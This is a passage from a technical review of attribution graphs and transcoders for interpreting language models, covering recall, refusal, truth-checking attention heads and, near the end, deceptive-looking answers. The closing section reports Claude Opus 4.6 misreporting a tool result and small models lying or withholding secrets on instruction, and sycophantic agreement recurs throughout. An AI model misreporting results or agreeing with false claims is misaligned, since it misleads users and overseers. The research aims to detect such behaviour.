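J is the sum over every route between the two places. At each layer, a contribution can stay in its own token's stream, which leaves it unchanged apart from normalisation. An attention head can also copy it from token j to token i, which multiplies it by the attention weight Aᵢⱼ and the head's matrices, Wₒ · Wᵥ. If the source feature is at the user's "Sydney" and the target feature is at the last token, every route passes through at least one attention head. If both are at the same token and the contribution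 stays in the stream, the weight is the overlap between what the source writes and what the target reads.

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its weight is a sum over all the layers k that it writes to before the target reads the stream:

w(s→t) = Σₖ dₛₖᵀ · Jₖ→ₜ · eₜ

The edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU is applied, apart from any constant term. Edges also come from error nodes and prompt tokens, for which the error vector or the token's initial vector replaces zₛ · dₛ. When the target is an output word's logit, the word's row in the output matrix replaces eₜ.

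Hanna and Ameisen compute all the edges into a target with one backward pass, rather than calculating each pair of nodes separately. They send the target's encoder vector backwards through the frozen model. They start from the most likely next tokens, taking as many as they need to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, and then repeat the process for up to 7,500 of the most influential features. This takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

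The backward pass can start from any direction in the stream, not only from an output word. A researcher could start from a truth direction and find the features that push a statement towards "true" or "false". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) presents a framework for this kind of attribution to concepts.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has claimed that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model is about to name a city. The researcher chooses the false answer's logit minus the true answer's as the target:

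D = logit("Sydney") − logit("Canberra")

D is the negative of the logit difference Δ used earlier, so it is positive when the false answer has the higher logit. In this invented graph, only three nodes have edges to D.

| Node | Activation | Weight | Contribution to D | Share of absolute influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" feature | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 33% |
| "Say something false" feature | 1.5 | 1.4 | +2.1 | 58% |
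| Error node | – | – | +0.3 | 8% |
| Total | | | +1.2 | |

The logit for "Sydney" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "Canberra", so "Sydney" is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely. The model represents the correct answer, and that feature reduces D, but the other feature increases D by more. If the labels are right, an override would look like this in a graph. The absolute values of the contributions sum to 1.2 + 2.1 + 0.3 = 3.6, and the error node accounts for 0.3 of that, or about 8%.

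Without the "say something false" feature, the contributions would add up to −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9, which would make "Canberra" about 2.5 times as likely as "Sydney". The real model may behave differently.

The prediction of −0.9 uses only the feature's direct edge to D. Suppose the feature also lowers the activation of the "correct answer" feature by 0.5. Removing the first feature would then raise that activation from 2.0 to 2.5, so the "correct answer" feature's contribution to D would become −1.5 and D would become −1.2. The full graph would include this indirect effect, but not features that are inactive on the original prompt. One of these might become active after the removal and push the answer back towards "Sydney".

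In the real model, the removal can also change the attention weights and the divisors that the graph holds fixed. The graph holds the transcoder's error fixed at +0.3 too, although the error would probably change once the stream did. The transcoder might also calculate the MLP's output differently from the MLP itself, so the two can agree on the original prompt but respond differently to a change.

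Measuring the direct effect of one feature on another is a weak test of an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues note that, with attention held fixed, this effect is nearly certain to match the graph's edge, because the effect and the edge both come from the same decoder and encoder vectors. Effects further along the chain are a better test.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Direct edges to the output aren't enough to decide which nodes to keep, since a feature may act mainly through other features. Hanna and Ameisen found an example in Qwen-3 14B, which correctly continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Features for "accountant" were already active when the model predicted "an", and raising or lowering such features in similar sentences changed how likely it was to choose "an". The effect was much weaker when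 the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features must act partly through others, such as features for saying "a" or "an".

The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues therefore counts indirect paths as well. It takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If N is the matrix of these shares, N² contains the influence along paths of two edges, N³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other node is

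B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then removes the weakest of the remaining edges, keeping about 98% of their influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

Counting indirect influence can change how much of an answer seems to be explained. In the Sydney example, the error node's direct share was 8.3%. Suppose that half of the input to the "say something false" feature, by absolute value, came from error nodes in earlier layers. Half of the feature's 58.3% share would then be traced to those nodes, raising the total for error nodes to 37.5%. The feature would still have a clear label and a strong effect on the answer, but a researcher could explain only half of what activated it.

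Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary. In one of their graphs, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the same 80% for nodes but 95% for edges. In the Sydney example, keeping only the largest contributions that cover 80% of the influence would leave the two features but remove the error node, so a pruned graph can look more complete than the full one. Using absolute values helps in studying false answers, though, because a feature that supports the true answer still counts as influential when the model gives a false one.

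### Labels and supernodes

To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, the output words it promotes and the features it is connected to. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in late layers often promote a particular output word. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

The labels are easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked theirs on the addition of two numbers below 100, where they could test every possible input, and found that they had made many mistakes when working from example texts alone. For instance, they had labeled a feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A label such as "say something false" would be much harder to check. The feature might instead respond to fiction, to quoted mistakes or to the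 word "not", all of which are common in texts that contain false statements.

Many features in a graph also have nearly the same role. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Researchers therefore combine related features into *supernodes*. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode. In their simplified graph, this supernode leads to features that promote an answer with D in the right place. Similar paths start from "Analytics" and "Group". Reversing the sign of the features for one of these words weakened the features for its initial, as expected from the graph.

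This grouping depends on the researcher's judgement. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues included in a "Michael Jordan" supernode is more strongly active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Their simplified diagrams also leave out parts of the graph that they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. A simplified diagram is therefore one interpretation of the full graph, which may support others.

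### Transcoders or plain neurons

The steps after training work with any unit that is active on only part of the input, but Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders, mainly because they produce shorter paths. With 10 million features in each type of transcoder, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. In many models, the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so later layers have to amplify information or it gets drowned out. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each round of amplification, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent all the rounds with one feature.

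For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced these to features in layer 1, which is much easier to read but may hide real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Someone tracing a false answer could then miss the layers in which a true and a false candidate compete.

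Cross-layer transcoders seem to capture more of the computation than per-layer ones. In a representative pair of graphs, the replacement score, which is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens, was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2, a small model, cross-layer transcoders generally did better for the same number of parameters, but not dramatically.

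Both kinds can distort how a model represents a concept. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. For example, there is evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. A general truth direction might similarly break up into many narrow features, none of which a researcher would label "true".

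Plain neurons avoid part of this problem, because they belong to the original model and leave no reconstruction error. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, however, they did much worse than either kind of transcoder. Arora and colleagues call this test unfair because it set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. They also criticise other comparisons for using an MLP's output vector instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Each neuron has its own nonlinear function, which makes the model more likely to use it for something specific, while the output vector mixes all the neurons.

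They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the difference. Circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger to do the same. With the best ranking method, circuits of neurons were as small and accurate as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a model's activity at one place instead of imitating an MLP.

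Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Anthropic's researchers had found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

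These results make neurons a serious alternative to cross-layer transcoders, but they don't show that neurons are better. The direct comparison was with sparse autoencoders, on a simple grammatical task. In the Dallas example, the researchers knew which groups to expect when they picked the 23 neurons, and their diagram omits the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily. Their method replaces the nonlinear parts of the model with linear approximations when it ranks neurons, so its edges need testing too.

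### Open tools and automated labelling

Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Given a model, a matching set of transcoders and a single prompt, it computes and prunes the graph, then displays it in a browser. Users can also set a feature to a new value to see how the output changes. The library accepts a difference between logits as the target, as in the Sydney example. It can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open work had stopped at 2 billion.

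Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, lets people use the same method without programming. Lindsey and colleagues report that people have generated more than 7,000 graphs there. As with circuit-tracer, users can build graphs only for models whose weights are public and for which someone has trained transcoders.

Training the transcoders is the step that takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training data, they estimate 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present CLT-Forge, an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. They trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in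 17 hours on eight H100s, and compressed the model's recorded activity from about 20 terabytes to 4. CLT-Forge then uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs.

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do this work. The model describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the output words that it promotes or suppresses most. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups called supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups where necessary. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

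Patel and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions that require an intermediate step, like the one about Dallas. The step was an American state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, which is good evidence that the supernodes correspond to something the model uses.

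Another test compared the method's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model received a description of a group and had to pick the one feature that belonged to it from a list of ten. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups and 81% with the automatic groups closest to them in size. This shows that the automatic groups are easy to describe, but not that they reflect how the model being studied works. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found.

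Finding "Texas" is also easier than finding the cause of a false answer. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's top predictions, from which it can presumably work out that the intermediate step is Texas. A graph of a false answer has no agreed list of intermediate steps to check the labels against. A labelling model given a plainly false prediction might label a vaguely related feature "deception". The method also ignores the edges between features and each feature's layer and position in the prompt. A researcher would need that information to tell a feature for the user's mistake from a feature for the model's own upcoming answer.

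### One prompt, one token and fixed attention

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to "execution traces", which record one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. A graph in which a "say something false" feature outweighs the correct answer would explain only one false answer about Australia. To claim a general mechanism, a researcher would have to find the same features playing the same roles across many questions and wordings.

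An attribution graph covers a single output token. If the model replies "You're right, it's Sydney", the model may settle on its answer at "right". A graph for "Sydney" might then trace the answer mostly to the model's own opening words, and the researcher would need another graph to find out why the model started with them.

The other built-in gap comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. The graph shows what information moves between tokens, but not why the attention heads move it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is that the heads attend to that word because it also followed "Aunt". They found many cases in which this gap made the graph essentially useless. Researchers have since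 proposed an extension that also explains attention patterns.

This gap matters especially for sycophancy, because attention heads carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. A graph could show that the user's "Sydney" contributes to the answer without showing why the heads attended to it. If a feature marked the user's claim as false and made the heads attend less to it, the graph would have no edge for that effect.

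## Reading graphs of recall and truth-checking

Researchers have had the most success with attribution graphs of questions that a model answers correctly or declines to answer. They have used these graphs to trace how a model recalls a fact through an intermediate step, and how it chooses between answering and saying it doesn't know. Researchers later extended the method to explain attention as well, and this version has come closest to tracing how a model checks whether a stated answer is true.

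### Two-step recall

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One graph covers the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku completes with "Austin". It contains a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together these activate features that promote "Austin". The shortcut leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

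To test the graph in Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time, setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

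They also swapped the intermediate step. They took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state they had inserted, so this is good evidence that the "Texas" features represent the state Haiku uses to reach the answer. Swaps in which the replacement was not an American state needed stronger activations. The state swaps by Zahedi and colleagues in Gemma and the neuron groups that Arora and colleagues found in Llama also support two-step recall, so it does not seem limited to Haiku or to transcoders.

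Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graph also ends with recall, and none of its groups checks whether "Austin" is right. A model may not need such a check to answer a simple question.

### The choice between answering and declining

Recall can also fail because the model has no stored answer. Without chat formatting, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is a guess about an unfamiliar name. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, Haiku instead responds with an apology for being unable to find a record of him.

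Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of that apology. Features related to sport push the model toward naming a sport, but they are outweighed by a second path through a group of "can't answer" features. This group tends to be active where an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that are active in nearly all user-assistant conversations directly activate the group, so declining appears to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

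For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the "known answer" features in four conversations:

| Question | "Can't answer" features | Normal reply | Change to "known answer" features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
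| Michael Jordan's sport | Inactive or weak | "Basketball" | Inhibited | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Active | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Active | Declines | Activated | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Inhibited | A famous paper he did not write | Inhibited strongly | Declines |

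Haiku's answer to the Karpathy question is a hallucination, meaning that it is fluent but made up. Haiku credits him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in his field that other people wrote. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt are also active, though more weakly. Haiku seems to recognise the name, and this suppresses the default even though the model can't recall a paper. It then produces a plausible guess.

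This explanation is probably incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Of the five links, the circuit covers reading the name in the question and part of selecting what to say, but not assessing whether an answer is true. Recognising the name can allow the model to answer before it has any particular answer to assess. Haiku presumably recognises "Australia" equally well whether it then outputs "Canberra" or "Sydney".

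### Recognition and refusal in open models

Before Anthropic published these graphs, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models, in work that later passed peer review. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, they calculated

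s = f(known) − f(unknown)

where f is the fraction of names on which the feature is active. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, and picked one for unknown names in the same way with the sign reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine" as the title of a Beatles song.

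On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and preventing every component from writing along the "unknown" direction reduced them greatly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in Haiku, the interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream.

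Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which has had no chat training. Chat training therefore seems to connect refusal to a recognition signal that the base model already has. The signal also affects recall. Two attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. An unfamiliar name may lead to a refusal and stop the model from looking up facts. The Haiku graphs couldn't show the effect on lookup because they hold attention fixed.

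Another of their features comes closer to assessing an answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, it is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Just before the model replied, this feature distinguished questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding refusals. The correlation is modest, and it concerns the model's chances of answering a question correctly rather than the truth of a particular statement.

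In the preprint *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The familiarity direction was the difference between the mean layer-30 activations for the well-known names and for the rest. Subtracting it raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals about the others from 73% to 0%, and Gemma invented fluent biographies for them. Random directions of the same size produced garbled text and no refusals. However, Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it and steered at every token of the reply. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not how much the model relies on it without steering.

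Recognising that a name is unfamiliar doesn't always lead a model to decline to answer. Brzezinka also tested the largest models from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3. Probes separated real from invented names with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, although a classifier that used only the names' spelling reached 0.79. None of the three models refused in 1,600 answers. Gemma refused 52–64% of questions about real people and 3% of questions about cities, so its refusals don't depend on familiarity alone.

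Informal, non-peer-reviewed experiments on the base version of Gemma 2 2B raise doubts about how compact the mechanism is. A total of 4,697 transcoder features were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin prompt at double strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer, but adding them at five times their strength lowered it to 1.6%. Many of these features could just represent basketball, so this is weak evidence about recognition. Removing them from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 73% to 42%, but removing equally many random features lowered it about as much. A set of 106 features shared by three famous names had less effect than random features.

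Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the choice in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary information. They measured

M = (highest logit of a token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of a token that starts an admission of ignorance)

just before the reply. M was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it still favoured answering in 27% of them. To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each head and MLP. They trained the gates to raise M on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. Components whose gates resisted the pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components.

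On unanswerable questions, support for answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers, and the push to decline came mostly after that. In Haiku, by contrast, declining appears to be the default, which recognising the subject has to override. The two accounts may describe different models, or different reasons for declining, since a user can ask an unanswerable question about a familiar subject. The names Nguyen and colleagues give their components can also mislead. Removing the components they call "commitment-promoting" caused far more changes from declining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%). The training had selected components for how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, so such a component does not necessarily push towards an answer every time.

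### Explaining where a head attends

None of the Haiku graphs described so far explains why an attention head reads from one token rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap with QK attributions. "Q" stands for query, the position that receives information, and "K" for key, a position it might come from. A head multiplies the residual stream xᵢ at the query position by one matrix, W_Q, and the stream xⱼ at the key position by another, W_K. Apart from a constant scale, the dot product of the results is the attention score:

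sᵢⱼ = (W_Q · xᵢ) · (W_K · xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ · W_K

The head then applies a softmax to the scores for all key positions, which gives the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. Because the score is linear in each of the two streams, it splits into separate products of features. Kamath and colleagues train sparse autoencoders to write each stream as a sum of feature vectors d times their activations z, plus a constant vector and an error. Substituting both sums gives

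sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ zₘ · zₙ · (dₘᵀ · W_QK · dₙ) + terms that involve a constant or an error

where m runs over the features at the query position and n over those at the key position. Each product shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

Suppose that a "yellow" feature at the query has an activation of 2.0, a "banana" feature at the key has an activation of 1.5, and their interaction in one head is 0.8. The pair adds 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the attention score. If "red" has the same activation as "yellow" but an interaction of −0.6 with "banana", that pair adds −1.8 instead. The scores differ by 4.2, so if nothing else changed, the weight on "banana" relative to any other token would be e^4.2 ≈ 67 times as large with "yellow" as with "red". These numbers are invented, but real heads can behave similarly.

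A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge in the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, head h contributes

loading(h) = zₛ · zₜ · (dₜᵀ · Wₒ · Wᵥ · dₛ) · Aₜₛ

where Aₜₛ is the weight that the head gives the source's position when it writes to the target's. Between features many layers apart, information could take an enormous number of routes through successive heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore use features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The disadvantage is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, and may hold only for the prompt in question.

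QK attributions explain attention scores better than they explain attention weights. A head can attend to one token because another scored poorly, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Many models also rotate the query and key vectors according to token position, which the simple formula leaves out.

### From Aunt Sally to multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues found two stages in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, whose original graph omitted the reason for attending to "Sally". First, heads at "Sally" attend to the preceding "Aunt", because "first name" features at "Sally" match features for a title before a name. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the important heads, Haiku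 predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated for the loss. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many.

The method also explained how Haiku gives "grand" as the opposite of the French word "petit". Some attention heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and they attend to "petit" partly because "opposite" features are active at the query. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made Haiku predict synonyms of "petit" instead.

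In an example more relevant to truth, Haiku had to choose whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The attention heads that copy the chosen letter into the answer attend to the option where "correct answer" features are active. They always do this to some extent, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at A or C shifted Haiku's choice.

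If the label is right, these features connect an assessment of the options to the selection of an answer. But the model chose the correct option here, so the features could instead mark whichever option it is going to choose, whatever its reason. A prompt that asks for a wrong option would help distinguish these explanations. Kamath and colleagues also couldn't fully trace how the features arise. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and for "end of World War 2" in the question contribute to them, but error nodes hide how the information from the question arrives.

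### Heads that compare a stated answer with the facts

The most direct evidence of a truth check comes from a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall "yellow" first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to "correct answer" features and, before those, features for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" led to features for false statements about equalities and, before those, features for discordant statements. Both paths led back to the token "banana", where the active features differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. The heads that carried the information clearly differed, with "concordance heads" carrying it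 in the yellow prompt and "discordance heads" in the red one.

QK attributions show that, at the colour word, "yellow" features interact with "banana" features to raise the concordance heads' attention to "banana" and lower the discordance heads' attention to it. "Red" features have the opposite effects. When concordance heads attend to "banana", they convert the information there into "plausible property" features, while discordance heads convert similar input into "discordant statement" features. The comparison between colour and fruit therefore takes place in the attention scores. A graph that treats attention as fixed would show only that "banana" led to "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other.

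In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only where these heads compute their queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku changed its answer to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, which must all fit, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

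The same heads distinguished "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". At "23", features for numbers spaced five apart matched the "5" and clashed with the "6". Again, Haiku showed no clear sign of working out the sum first. It seemed to test a property that the right answer would have, much as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying. Kamath and colleagues note that other researchers have found "consistency heads" in open models, which also suggests that models use different mechanisms to check an answer and to compute one.

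This means that assessment, the third link in the path from question to answer, can operate separately from recall, the second. A model could reject "Sydney" without recalling "Canberra", or recall "Canberra" when asked directly and still fail to detect that a user's "Sydney" is wrong. This would help explain how Pandey's Qwen3-8B could agree with every false claim while a probe could tell many of them from true ones. However, no one has looked for concordance heads in that model.

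The heads may respond to close association rather than truth, the same doubt that Marks and Tegmark raised about smaller models. The false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia would be a useful test because Sydney is closely associated with Australia. To reject the claim, some head would have to detect that "Sydney" fits "Australia" but not "capital of Australia". Negated statements, such as "The color of a banana is not yellow", would also be useful tests. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and say that the range of properties these heads can check is still unclear.

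The prompts also ask Haiku for a verdict, and it gives the right one. When a model gives a sycophantic answer, the prompt may not have asked for a check, and the answer contradicts the result of any check the model makes. To connect the discordance heads to an override, a researcher would have to show that they still respond to the user's "Sydney" while the model agrees with it, and then find what outweighs their output.

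### Making attention sparse

Inspecting QK attributions takes a lot of work when dozens of heads carry the same edge. One alternative is to train a substitute for attention, just as transcoders substitute for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines such a substitute, called Lorsa, with transcoders in a two-layer model. It produces a clear graph of induction, the kind of copying seen in "Aunt Sally", but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents ACC++, a method that needs no substitute. It uses the original model's activity and W_QK matrices to identify the signals behind each attention decision from a single run.

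Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They continue the training of an existing model with an on-off gate on each connection between a query position i and a key position j:

Gᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), otherwise 0

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the head's query and key vectors, and σ is the sigmoid function used in logistic regression. The head multiplies its ordinary attention weight by Gᵢⱼ, so a closed gate blocks the connection. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the error in predicting the next token below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the model predicts well enough and eases if its predictions get worse.

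After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. Prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B. On a task that required GPT-2 to copy a letter from earlier in the prompt, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

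Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared their attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version, and calculating the heads' contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of the five heads depended mainly on the "opposite" and "large" features, which resembles Kamath and colleagues' finding that Haiku combines the ideas of an opposite and an adjective.

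The additional training that makes a model easier to trace may also change how it reaches its answers, even if its prediction loss stays similar. The training used general text, where false answers under social pressure are probably rare, so it could remove or reroute the connections that produce them with little effect on the loss. A researcher studying sycophancy would first have to check that the sparse model still gives sycophantic answers to the same users on the same questions, and then that interventions on the heads it uses have similar effects in the original model. Draye and colleagues have built attribution graphs only for GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would take too much computation.

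## Attribution graphs of answers that look deceptive

A team at a Singaporean government agency, a student in Ohio and Anthropic have each built attribution graphs of answers that look deceptive. Anthropic's graph covers a false report of what a software tool had returned. The two smaller studies cover a small open model that withheld a secret, or gave a wrong answer, because the prompt told it to. Campbell and colleagues had already found attention heads that matter when a model lies on instruction, but a graph can also suggest what information the model combines to produce the answer.

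### A misreported tool result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes how the model misreported tool results in automated tests. When a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model typically claimed that the tool had returned the more expected one. In one test, the tool gave 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The model had correctly worked out that the answer was 491, and it told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

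The researchers traced the number with an attribution graph. They used weakly causal crosscoders, which reconstruct the residual stream, whereas transcoders approximate the MLPs. Each crosscoder feature reads the stream at one layer and helps reconstruct it at that layer and later ones.

The published schematic shows two paths that lead toward different numbers. One starts at the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. The other starts at the user's description of a program, where an "ends in 91" feature was active because the model had worked out the answer while reading, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its report, attention carried information from both places, and the earlier answer outweighed the tool's.

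As a report of what the tool returned, 491 is an override, because the model represented 492. But 491 was the model's own solution to the problem, and the path that produced it requires no information about what the user believes or wants to hear.

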